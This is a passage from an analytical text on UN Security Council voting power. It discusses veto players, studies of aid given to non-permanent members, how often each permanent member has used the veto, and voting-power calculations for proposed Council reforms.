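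Political scientists often use "veto player" in a broader sense, which George Tsebelis developed in *Veto Players* (2002). It means any person or group whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. The constitution creates some veto players, such as a president or a second chamber of parliament. Others, such as the parties in a governing coalition, arise from politics and can disappear at the next election. A group can be a single veto player with its own internal voting rule. In this sense, the Council has six veto players: the five permanent members and the ten other members as a group, which agrees when at least four of them do.

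Tsebelis argues that policy becomes harder to change as veto players' preferences grow further apart, and that adding a veto player matters only if it widens the range of preferences. Suppose policies lie on a line, the status quo is 0, and the permanent members' ideal points are 2, 4, 5, 8 and 10. The member at 2 will reject anything beyond 4, so only drafts between 0 and 4 can pass. If the member at 5 moved to 9, nothing would change. If the member at 10 moved to −1 instead, no draft could pass. This explains how the Council can have long periods of agreement and long periods of deadlock under the same voting rule, with the same five vetoes.

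### What a seat pays

Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth*, compared the foreign aid that developing countries received on and off the Council to test whether non-permanent members get anything. Their data on US aid run from 1946 to 2001. They controlled for each country's usual level of aid, worldwide changes from year to year and regional trends.

On average, US aid was 59% higher while a country held a seat, but this estimate is uncertain and statistically significant only at the 10% level. Aid from UN agencies was 8% higher, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

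The timing of the aid is stronger evidence than the averages. Kuziemko and Werker ranked years by the number of *New York Times* articles mentioning both the United Nations and the Security Council. Non-permanent members received essentially no extra US aid in the quietest third of years, but nearly 170% more than usual in the busiest third. Countries begin campaigning for a seat years in advance, so they can hardly arrange to serve during a crisis.

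US aid was also at its normal level in the year before a country's election to the Council. It rose in the election year, peaked in the second year of the term, and then returned close to its old level. If a seat had merely made a poor country's needs better known, the increase should have lasted longer.

Kuziemko and Werker estimate that a typical developing country on the Council receives an extra 16 million dollars a year in US aid, or 45 million in an important year. The percentages behind these figures depend heavily on how one treats years in which a country received no US aid. They entered those years as one dollar so that they could take logarithms, which makes a change from no aid to some aid look enormous. When they leave those years out, the gain in the busiest years falls from about 170% to about 40%, and members in the quietest years receive about 40% less than usual. With or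 without those years, aid is higher when the Council matters more.

The United States may also use indirect channels. Kuziemko and Werker found a clear effect at only one UN agency, the children's fund UNICEF, whose director had always been American. UNICEF's aid to members rose by 63% in important years.

Using data on 197 countries from 1951 to 2004, Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2008) found in *Global Horse Trading* that non-permanent members were also more likely than other countries to take part in an International Monetary Fund (IMF) programme, even after allowing for economic and political differences. They found evidence, too, that the Fund attached fewer conditions to these members' loans. The Fund's largest shareholders, led by the United States, have the most influence over its lending.

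Data that follow many countries over many years can easily produce false positives. *Foreign aid funnel* checks for this with a placebo test of aid findings that James Vreeland and Axel Dreher published in 2014. The test shuffles the dates of countries' terms on the Council to create thousands of plausible but invented membership histories. If the invented terms had often appeared to raise aid as much as the real ones, the original findings would probably be due to chance. The test has overturned findings in other fields, but here it "largely validates" the original results.

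The payments seem to be for members' votes rather than for their seats. Dreher, Lang and colleagues (2018), in *Buying Votes and International Organizations*, examined how members voted between 1960 and 2015. Allies of the United States received more US aid when they voted with it. Countries less close to the United States received IMF loans for doing the same. Dreher and colleagues explain this as a way for the US government to avoid being seen to pay them. Members that voted against the United States received neither.

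Governments may gain security as well as money. *UN Security Council membership* (2023) reports that a seat reduces a country's involvement in militarised disputes. It is more doubtful whether the money benefits the population, because leaders with easy access to outside funds depend less on their taxpayers. Researchers disagree about whether this harms growth and democracy.

### Do the payments contradict the prediction of zero?

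Kuziemko and Werker note that Barry O'Neill, who applied the Shapley–Shubik index to the Council in 1996, raised the possibility that non-permanent members have too little power to be worth bribing. Governments do pay for these members' votes, so a forecast of zero is wrong. The payments do not refute the theorem about the core, because governments bargain under conditions that differ from its assumptions.

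The theorem applies when a sponsor needs any four of ten interchangeable votes and can make the members compete to supply them. But the sponsor often wants all ten. Most resolutions pass unanimously, and a government seeking support for a war or sanctions may value a unanimous vote far more than the minimum of nine. If it insists on unanimity, no member is replaceable, and the core allows the ten any share of the gains, from none to all.

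When another country competes for the same votes, a sponsor has to outbid it as well as find the members who would accept the least for their support. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, for example, the United States reportedly promised "rich rewards" to non-permanent members for their support, while France lobbied them to withhold it.

Urgency could have the same effect. The extra aid is concentrated in years of crisis, when a sponsor has the least time for many rounds of talks. In the bargaining example, the ten get a substantial share because the deadline is near. The studies of aid don't test this explanation against the others.

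Some payments may only compensate a government for an unpopular vote. A sponsor can also punish a government that withholds its vote, at no cost to itself. The United States cut aid to Yemen after Yemen refused to vote for the use of force against Iraq following the invasion of Kuwait.

The payments are also small compared with the stakes. If all ten non-permanent members received 45 million dollars each in an important year, the total would be 450 million. That would equal the 1.9% share that the Shapley–Shubik index gives the ten only if the year's decisions were worth about 24 billion dollars to the sponsors, which is not much for a year that includes a war. The payments could easily be close to zero as a share of what the permanent members gain.

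The aid data also cover only one kind of gain. Felsenthal and Machover argued that a Council resolution can help or harm every member, however it votes. A non-permanent member that gets a paragraph about its own region into a resolution has gained something from its seat that doesn't appear in aid statistics.

### How the permanent members use their vetoes

The permanent members' gains are harder to count, since a veto mostly prevents things. The vetoes themselves are on record, and according to Security Council Report, the permanent members had cast 320 of them on 264 drafts and amendments by the end of 2025.

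| Permanent member | Vetoes, 1946–2025 |
|---|---|
| Soviet Union, later Russia | 155 |
| United States | 94 |
| United Kingdom | 30 |
| China | 21 |
| France | 18 |

These add up to only 318. The other two vetoes blocked candidates for Secretary-General, in 1953 and 1996. Members cast them in private meetings, and the official communiqués did not name the countries responsible. The Soviet Union later acknowledged casting the 1953 veto, and the United States acknowledged casting the 1996 one.

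The five permanent members have thus used the same formal power very differently. One reason is that a member only needs its veto when a draft has at least nine votes without its support, which seldom happens to a member that is rarely outvoted. In the UN's first two decades, when most member states leaned towards the West, the Soviet Union used its veto often and the United States never did. Of the 96 Soviet vetoes during the Cold War, 37 blocked countries from joining the UN. After decolonisation changed the membership, the positions reversed. The United States cast its first veto on 17 March 1970 and has used the veto more than any other member since then, most often to protect Israel.

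France and the United Kingdom cast many of their vetoes alongside the United States. Between 1974 and 1981, the three jointly vetoed ten drafts on South Africa and its occupation of Namibia. The United Kingdom also vetoed seven drafts on Southern Rhodesia, five of them alone. Neither France nor the United Kingdom has cast a veto since December 1989, when both joined the United States in vetoing a draft that condemned the US invasion of Panama.

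The People's Republic of China has cast 20 of China's 21 vetoes, 15 of them since 2007. Russia also voted against all 15 of those drafts, so by the usual test China's veto decided none of the outcomes. But China's votes spared Russia from vetoing alone, which may matter to both governments. When China did not want to join a Russian veto, it usually abstained, as it did on several drafts about Syria.

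Vetoes have become more frequent as relations between the permanent members have worsened. In the 1990s, they defeated ten drafts, the fewest of any decade. They defeated 30 drafts in the 25 years from 1990 to 2014, and 37 in the ten years from 2015 to 2024. Fourteen of the 37 concerned the civil war in Syria. In 2026, Russia and China together vetoed at least two more drafts, on the Strait of Hormuz in April and on the Iran sanctions panel in September.

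### Vetoes that nobody casts

Counting vetoes misses every draft that a sponsor weakened or dropped because a permanent member would have vetoed it. Diplomats call this the "hidden" or "pocket" veto. Security Council Report says explicit or implicit veto threats prevented meaningful action against atrocities in Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Sudan. Columbia SIPA's *Bargaining in the UN Security Council* describes the vote as the last step in a long bargaining process that begins with choosing which issues the Council takes up.

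If every government knew what the others would accept, and sponsors only wanted to pass resolutions, nobody would cast a veto. A sponsor would either change the draft until it could pass or not submit it. In the 264 recorded cases, therefore, the sponsor either misjudged a permanent member or wanted to make it vote no in public. The sponsors of the Hormuz draft, who had weakened it to win abstentions, seem to have misjudged Russia and China. Before the 2003 war in Iraq, by contrast, the United States and the United Kingdom never put their final draft to a vote, so no veto was recorded.

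Pocket vetoes are hard to document. A draft leaves a written record only if its sponsor circulates it as a Council document, and sponsors usually do this only when they expect it to pass. Security Council Report suggests that an independent institute could record veto threats, including what the draft contained, who made the threat and how. Even then, the people present could disagree about whether a remark was a threat.

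The choice of a Secretary-General is a rare case in which some of the bargaining is visible. The General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Council's recommendation, which each permanent member can veto. To avoid open vetoes, Council members hold informal polls in which they "encourage" or "discourage" each candidate. At a late stage, the permanent members can be given ballots of a different colour, so candidates can see whether a veto is likely and withdraw. In the coloured poll of October 2016, António Guterres received 13 "encourage" votes and no "discourage" votes, and the Council recommended him the next day. Whoever takes office in January 2027 must also avoid a veto from any of the five permanent members.

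A threat to veto is weaker when a superpower can change the status quo without the Council, alone or with an ally. *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (Voeten 2001) studies this situation. Suppose again that policies lie on a line, with the status quo at 0. The superpower wants 10, and a rival with a veto wants 2. Normally the rival would reject anything beyond 4. But suppose the superpower can bring about 10 on its own, and finds doing so as bad as accepting a policy three units from its ideal. Both sides then prefer any resolution between 7 and 10 to unilateral action.

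The superpower therefore gets agreements that would otherwise be vetoed, although it usually has to accept less than its ideal. If the rival doubts that the superpower would act alone, the talks can fail and end in unilateral action that everyone would rather have avoided. A veto holder can block the Council's approval, but other states can still act without it, as NATO did when it bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 and the United States did when it invaded Iraq in 2003.

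### When the ten act together

Acting as a bloc would end the competition that weakens the non-permanent members. If all ten always voted together, every resolution would need the agreement of the bloc and all five permanent members, and the bloc's share in the core could be anything from nothing to the whole prize. Since the six parties would be equally placed, an equal split would give the bloc a sixth of the prize, or about 1.7% for each of its members.

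The bloc is hard to keep together because each permanent member would gain by offering some of the ten a little more than 1.7% each to leave. A bloc of ten can still block a resolution if up to three members leave, because a sponsor needs four non-permanent votes. A bloc of seven can also block a resolution, but only if nobody leaves, since one defector and the three outsiders would supply the four votes. A larger bloc is therefore much safer, although its members share the gain more widely.

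In recent years the ten elected members have cooperated mainly by proposing resolutions, above all on the war in Gaza. On 25 March 2024 the Council adopted their draft demanding an immediate ceasefire for the rest of Ramadan. Fourteen members voted in favour and the United States abstained. Shortly before the vote, the sponsors had changed "permanent" ceasefire to "lasting" ceasefire to satisfy the United States. Russia proposed restoring "permanent", but the Council did not agree. The United States thus obtained a concession without voting for the text, because the sponsors needed it not to veto.

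A few non-permanent members can get a resolution to a vote if they are willing to replace one another as sponsors. In December 2016, Egypt withdrew a draft condemning Israeli settlements under pressure from Israel and the US president-elect, Donald Trump. Any Council member can propose a resolution, so New Zealand, Malaysia, Senegal and Venezuela put the draft forward the next day. It passed by 14 votes to none, with the United States abstaining.

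The ten non-permanent members have not overcome a determined veto by acting together. The United States vetoed their Gaza draft in November 2024 and two more in June and September 2025, each time against the votes of all fourteen other members.

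## How would proposed reforms change members' power?

A single veto can block a resolution that the other fourteen members support, and many governments want to change the voting rule for this reason. Most proposals would add seats to the Council, but they differ on whether the new members should have vetoes. Others would make the existing veto harder to use. Each proposal amounts to a new formula, which can be used to work out who would be a veto player and how often each member's vote would decide the outcome.

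### What governments have proposed

UN members have discussed the Council's membership since 2009 in a forum called the Intergovernmental Negotiations. According to the July 2025 version of its co-chairs' summary of governments' positions (United Nations, 2025), all members accept more two-year seats, and the Council would have 21 to 27 members. Governments disagree about new permanent seats and the veto.

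The Group of Four (Brazil, Germany, India and Japan) wants new permanent seats. Its draft resolution of July 2005, the UN General Assembly's *Security Council reform* (2005), would add six permanent and four two-year seats, for a total of 25, and raise the number of votes needed to 14. The new permanent members would not use the veto until a review fifteen years later decided whether they should have it. France was one of the draft's 27 sponsors. The group's more recent model has 25 or 26 seats, according to NDTV, and also postpones the decision on new vetoes.

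The African Union wants two more non-permanent seats and at least two permanent seats with every privilege of the existing ones, including the veto "if it continues to exist", as Sierra Leone's president put it (Bio (2025), in *Statement by H.E. President Julius Maada Bio*). The African Group (2026) considers the veto undemocratic and would like to abolish it eventually, but says all new permanent members should have it until then.

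Uniting for Consensus, a group represented by Italy, opposes new permanent seats because it thinks only regular elections keep members accountable. It proposes adding three seats with two-year terms and nine with longer terms, which would bring the Council to 27 members.

The co-chairs have suggested a compromise called "fixed regional seats". One of them, the Kuwaiti ambassador AlBanai (2026), describes it in *Recent developments and current state of the Inter-Governmental Negotiation*. It would add six or seven seats, each belonging to a region. The General Assembly would elect countries to these seats for long, renewable terms, and those countries would have the veto.

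None of these proposals is close to adoption. On 28 July 2026 the General Assembly decided to carry the negotiations into its next session. Japan's representative, speaking for the Group of Four, said that 119 governments had expressed support for adding both permanent and non-permanent seats (transcript, United Nations, *General Assembly*, 2026). That is a majority of the UN's 193 members, but ten short of the two-thirds needed to amend the Charter. Pakistan's representative responded to calls for a single negotiating text by saying that governments must first bring their positions closer together (press release, United Nations, *Adopting Several Drafts, General Assembly Decides to Immediately Continue Negotiations*). In September the Group of Four's foreign ministers called the negotiations "largely ineffective" and said they would also pursue reform elsewhere (IANS, *G4 ministers express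 'strong concern' over failure of UNSC reforms process*, 2026).

### More members, the same five vetoes

Until the review, the Group of Four's Council would have 25 members, a quota of 14 and five veto players. The five supply five of the 14 votes, so the rule is

f = P1P2P3P4P5 AND (at least 9 of the other 20).

The other twenty are the six new permanent members and fourteen members elected for two years. The formula gives all twenty the same power in any single vote, although the new permanent members would never have to stand for re-election. The longer terms that Uniting for Consensus proposes would not change a member's power under the formula either.

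The twenty members without a veto can vote in 1,048,576 ways, and 784,626 of these include at least nine yes votes. All 25 members can vote in 33,554,432 ways, so if members vote at random, the adoption probability is 2.3%, compared with 2.6% today. It hardly changes because the five vetoes are the main reason adoption is unlikely. All five permanent members vote yes only 3.1% of the time, and the need for other yes votes reduces this figure by a quarter, compared with a sixth now.

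The co-chairs' paper recommends keeping the present ratio of nine votes out of fifteen, but notes that this can be read as half plus one, 60%, or a majority plus one. For 25 members, 60% means 15 votes, while the other two readings give 14. A quota of 15 would lower the adoption probability to 1.8%.

Each of the twenty members without a veto would be decisive 0.45% of the time, compared with 0.51% for a non-permanent member now. Any twelve of them (60%) could together block a draft, while the "sixth veto" now takes seven of the ten non-permanent members (70%).

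The Uniting for Consensus plan gives almost the same result. With 27 members, five vetoes and a quota of 15 (half plus one), a proposal passes in 2.3% of vote patterns, and a member without a veto is decisive in 0.44% of them.

### What each added veto costs

Suppose that the review gave vetoes to the six new permanent members, or that they had them from the start, as African governments want. The formula would be

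f = P1P2...P11 AND (at least 3 of the other 14).

Only 16,278 vote patterns would pass a draft, or 0.05%. That is one pattern in about 2,000.

Giving a member a veto removes every winning coalition that lacks that member and keeps the rest. Rushdi and Rushdi use the identity that the number of coalitions in which a member is critical equals twice the number of winning coalitions that contain the member, minus the total number of winning coalitions. The number of coalitions that remain is therefore half the sum of the total number of winning coalitions and the number in which the member is critical, both counted before the veto is added.

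In the Council of 25 with five vetoes, each member without a veto is critical in 75,582 of the 784,626 winning coalitions. If one of them gains a veto, (784,626 + 75,582)/2 = 430,104 winning coalitions remain, or 55%. The less often a member was critical before gaining a veto, the closer this share is to one half. When the number of vetoes rises from ten to eleven, 50.6% of the winning coalitions remain.

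| Veto players among 25 members | Drafts that pass | Each veto player decisive | Each other member decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.34% | 4.68% | 0.45% |
| 6 | 1.28% | 2.56% | 0.19% |
| 7 | 0.69% | 1.38% | 0.07% |
| 9 | 0.19% | 0.38% | 0.008% |
| 11 | 0.05% | 0.10% | 0.0005% |

The six candidates for permanent seats therefore face a dilemma. If none of them had a veto, each would be decisive 0.45% of the time. A country that alone gained one would be decisive 2.56% of the time, but if all six gained one, each would be decisive only 0.10% of the time. Whatever the others have, each is decisive more often with a veto than without one, so none has a reason to decline it. The African argument for a veto does not depend on this calculation, because it is about equal status with the present five permanent members, and a veto would in any case raise a new member's power to prevent action from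 9.6% to 100%.

The random-voting assumption exaggerates how much new vetoes would reduce the chance of adopting a resolution. If every member voted yes 90% of the time, going from five vetoes to eleven would lower that chance from 59% to 31%. A new veto player that always voted the same way as an existing one would not lower it. But regional powers with interests of their own are unlikely to vote that way, and some would have a stake in blocking action on disputes where no permanent member now does.

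Fixed regional seats could turn the Council's ten two-year members into dummies in the yes-or-no model. AlBanai envisages a Council of at most about 22 members, which leaves room for seven new seats and would bring the number of veto players to twelve. The proposal doesn't set a quota. If the quota were half plus one, or 12 votes, the twelve veto players could pass resolutions by themselves, which would make the Council an oligarchy and the two-year members dummies. With a quota of 13, the twelve would also need a two-year member's vote, and 0.02% of vote patterns would pass. The two-year members would matter more if veto players abstained, because resolutions would then need more of the two-year members' votes.

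India has a different objection. Its representative said that nobody could grant a veto to a group without knowing "which country will exercise it", according to IANS's *India rejects proposal for third category of UNSC membership*. A voting-power formula gives the same result whichever country holds the seat, but governments that must live with the vetoes have good reason to ask who would hold them.

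### When two permanent members must object

One option in the co-chairs' paper is to require more than one negative vote from permanent members to block a draft. The paper suggests this for an enlarged Council in which new members also have vetoes, but the effect is easiest to see in the present one. If two permanent members must object, the rule is

f = (at least 4 of P1 to P5) AND (at least 9 of all 15 members).

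If all five permanent members vote yes, four of the ten others are enough, which gives the 848 coalitions that win under the current rule. If exactly one permanent member votes no, the draft needs five of the ten, and 638 sets of non-permanent members have at least five. Any of the five permanent members can be the one voting no, which adds 5 × 638 = 3,190 winning coalitions. The total is 4,038 out of 32,768, and the probability of adoption rises from 2.6% to 12.3%.

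No member has an individual veto under this rule. Any two permanent members can block a draft, as can one permanent member with six non-permanent members, or seven non-permanent members alone.

How often P1 is decisive depends on how the other four permanent members vote. If all four vote yes, P1 is decisive only when exactly four non-permanent members also vote yes, because P1's vote is then the ninth. This happens in 210 ways. If exactly one of the four votes no, P1 is decisive whenever at least five non-permanent members vote yes, because a no from P1 would be the second objection and would defeat the draft. This happens in 4 × 638 = 2,552 ways. P1 is thus decisive in 2,762 of 16,384 patterns, or 16.9%, compared with 5.2% now.

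However, P1's power to prevent action falls from 100% to 68%, because P1 is critical in only 2,762 of the 4,038 winning coalitions. Of the rest, 638 exclude P1 and can pass a resolution over its objection, and the other 638 include P1 but would win without it.

The two results are consistent because a member's chance of being decisive is always twice the adoption probability multiplied by its power to prevent. The reform cuts a permanent member's power to prevent by a third but makes adoption nearly five times as likely, so its chance of being decisive more than triples. Its support matters much more after the reform because none of the other four permanent members can defeat a draft alone any more.

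The effect does not continue indefinitely, as the table shows for the present fifteen members.

| Permanent members who must object to block | Drafts that pass | Permanent member decisive | Permanent member's power to prevent | Non-permanent member decisive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One (present rule) | 2.6% | 5.2% | 100% | 0.5% |
| Two | 12.3% | 16.9% | 68% | 4.4% |
| Three | 24.1% | 21.6% | 45% | 12.0% |
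| No veto at all | 30.4% | 18.3% | 30% | 18.3% |

If blocking a resolution took objections from several permanent members instead of one, a permanent member's vote would be decisive most often when three had to object. Above three, each permanent member would lose more from its reduced special status than it gained from resolutions being easier to adopt. Non-permanent members would gain power with each increase in the number of objections required.

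By the Shapley–Shubik index, however, the permanent members lose power under the two-objection rule, because the index measures shares of a fixed total. Each permanent member's share falls from 19.6% to 16.8%, and each non-permanent member's rises from 0.19% to 1.6%. A permanent member that cares about its relative power would count the reform as a loss, but one that wants a Council able to act might count it as a gain. In 2017, Gould and Rablen compared eleven reform proposals by measures of voting power and concluded that only a two-objection veto clearly improved on the present rule in both equity and efficiency.

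Unlike the present rule, this one also can't be described by giving each member a weight and setting a quota. P1 to P4 win with N1 to N5, and P1, P2, P3 and P5 win with N6 to N10. Exchanging members between these coalitions can produce P1 to P5 with N1 to N3, who lose because they have only eight votes, and P1, P2 and P3 with N4 to N10, who lose because P4 and P5 object. The exchange doesn't change the coalitions' combined weight, so under any weights and quota at least one of the new coalitions would still win.

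Permanent members cast 47 vetoes on 37 drafts between 2015 and 2024, according to Security Council Report. At most ten of those drafts can have received more than one veto, so if two vetoes had been needed to block a draft, at least 27 would have passed, assuming every government had voted the same way. These include the ceasefire draft of November 2024, which only the United States opposed. The Strait of Hormuz draft of April 2026 would still have failed, because both Russia and China opposed it.

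Under a two-objection rule, though, some governments would have voted differently. Whenever Russia vetoed alone, China would have had to decide whether it objected enough to vote no as well. The 27 is therefore probably too high, but nobody can work out from the voting records by how much.

The co-chairs list this option for an enlarged Council, where requiring two objections to block a resolution would not offset the effect of six more vetoes. With 25 members, eleven of them permanent, and a quota of 14, the adoption probability under that rule would be 0.57%. Requiring three objections would raise it to 3.0%, about today's level.

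### Other limits on the veto

The Quincy Institute (2024), a think tank in Washington, proposes that a veto should hold only if at least one other member of the Council, permanent or not, also votes no. Leaving aside the General Assembly's role in the proposal when a permanent member stands alone, this would add five winning coalitions to the 848, each made up of all members except one permanent member. No member would be a veto player any more, but the adoption probability would still round to 2.6%.

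The coin-tossing model is a poor guide here because fourteen members almost never agree by chance, yet they agreed repeatedly over Gaza. The reform would therefore have made a difference to some of the Council's most prominent failures, although the permanent member could have evaded it by persuading a single ally to vote no.

Another option in the co-chairs' paper is to let the General Assembly overrule a veto by a large majority. Let A be 1 if it does so. The rule becomes

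f = (at least 9 of all 15) AND (P1P2P3P4P5 OR A).

No permanent member has a veto in this larger game, because the Assembly can pass the draft without that member's support. The power each permanent member keeps depends on how often the Assembly would use this right. The probability of adoption would be 2.6% if the Assembly never used it and 30.4% if it always did.

Governments have also suggested limiting the veto to enforcement measures under Chapter VII of the Charter, such as sanctions and the use of force. The Council would then use the procedural formula for all other decisions. The double-veto problem would return unless the amendment said who decides what counts as an enforcement measure.

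### Promises not to use it

Some initiatives ask permanent members to limit their use of the veto without changing the Charter. In 2015 France and Mexico proposed that all five voluntarily agree not to use it in cases of mass atrocity. Security Council Report counts 107 governments that support the proposal, but France is the only permanent member among them.

In the same year a group of smaller states launched a code of conduct open to all UN members. Those who sign promise not to vote against a "credible" draft resolution to prevent or end genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. The United Kingdom made the word "credible" a condition. The code is supported by 130 member states, including France and the United Kingdom, but not China, Russia or the United States.

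Neither promise changes the voting rule f. A permanent member can still defeat a draft by breaking its word, so it is still a veto player. If France and the United Kingdom keep their promises, the rule for atrocity drafts is restricted to votes in which neither votes no, and a draft needs nine yes votes and no veto from the other three permanent members. Neither country has cast a veto since 1989, so the Council already works this way. The code asks even less of non-permanent members, because their abstentions have the same effect as no votes.

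In April 2022, two months after Russia invaded Ukraine, the General Assembly went a little further with resolution 76/262, which Liechtenstein led and France, the United Kingdom and the United States co-sponsored. The Assembly must now meet to debate the matter within ten working days of any veto, unless it is already discussing that matter in an emergency session. The member that cast the veto may speak first but doesn't have to explain itself, although every one so far has chosen to speak.

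Assembly debates on vetoes put political pressure on the members that cast them, but do not change a veto's effect. The pressure seems to be weak. In 2024 vetoes defeated seven drafts, the most since 1986. The debates may still have discouraged some vetoes that nobody knows about, and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza would probably have led to more vetoes whatever the Assembly did.

### The veto over the veto

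Every reform that changes the formula requires an amendment to the Charter. Under Article 108, two-thirds of the General Assembly's members must vote for it, and two-thirds of UN members must then ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Council. With 193 members, two-thirds is 129. The ratification rule is therefore

a = P1P2P3P4P5 AND (at least 124 of the other 188).

The rule for amending the UN Charter has the same form as the Council's own rule, so the same argument about weights applies. An amendment can pass without 64 of the countries that have no veto. A permanent member must outweigh those 64 together, so it needs a weight of at least 65 if each country without a veto has a weight of 1. Each of the five permanent members can block any amendment that would remove or weaken its veto.

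The five demanded this protection from the start. At San Francisco in 1945, the sponsoring governments said they could not accept a duty to act "in consequence of a decision in which they had not concurred". When smaller states resisted, the American senator Tom Connally told them they could go home and say they had defeated the veto, but they could also say they had torn up the Charter. He then ripped up a copy of the draft.

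A permanent member may ratify a reform that it did not vote for. When the Assembly voted in 1963 to enlarge the Council to fifteen, France and the Soviet Union voted against, and the United Kingdom and the United States abstained. All four had ratified the amendment by August 1965. But that reform left their vetoes intact. Giving up the individual veto would mean accepting decisions they had tried to stop. A higher average chance of being decisive would matter little to a government that mainly wants to protect itself or an ally.

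Article 108 also makes new vetoes very hard to take back. The Group of Four's draft would amend Articles 27 and 108 to reflect that the new permanent members would not yet have the veto. If the review after fifteen years gave them the same rights as the present five under both articles, limiting the veto later would need the consent of eleven governments instead of five.
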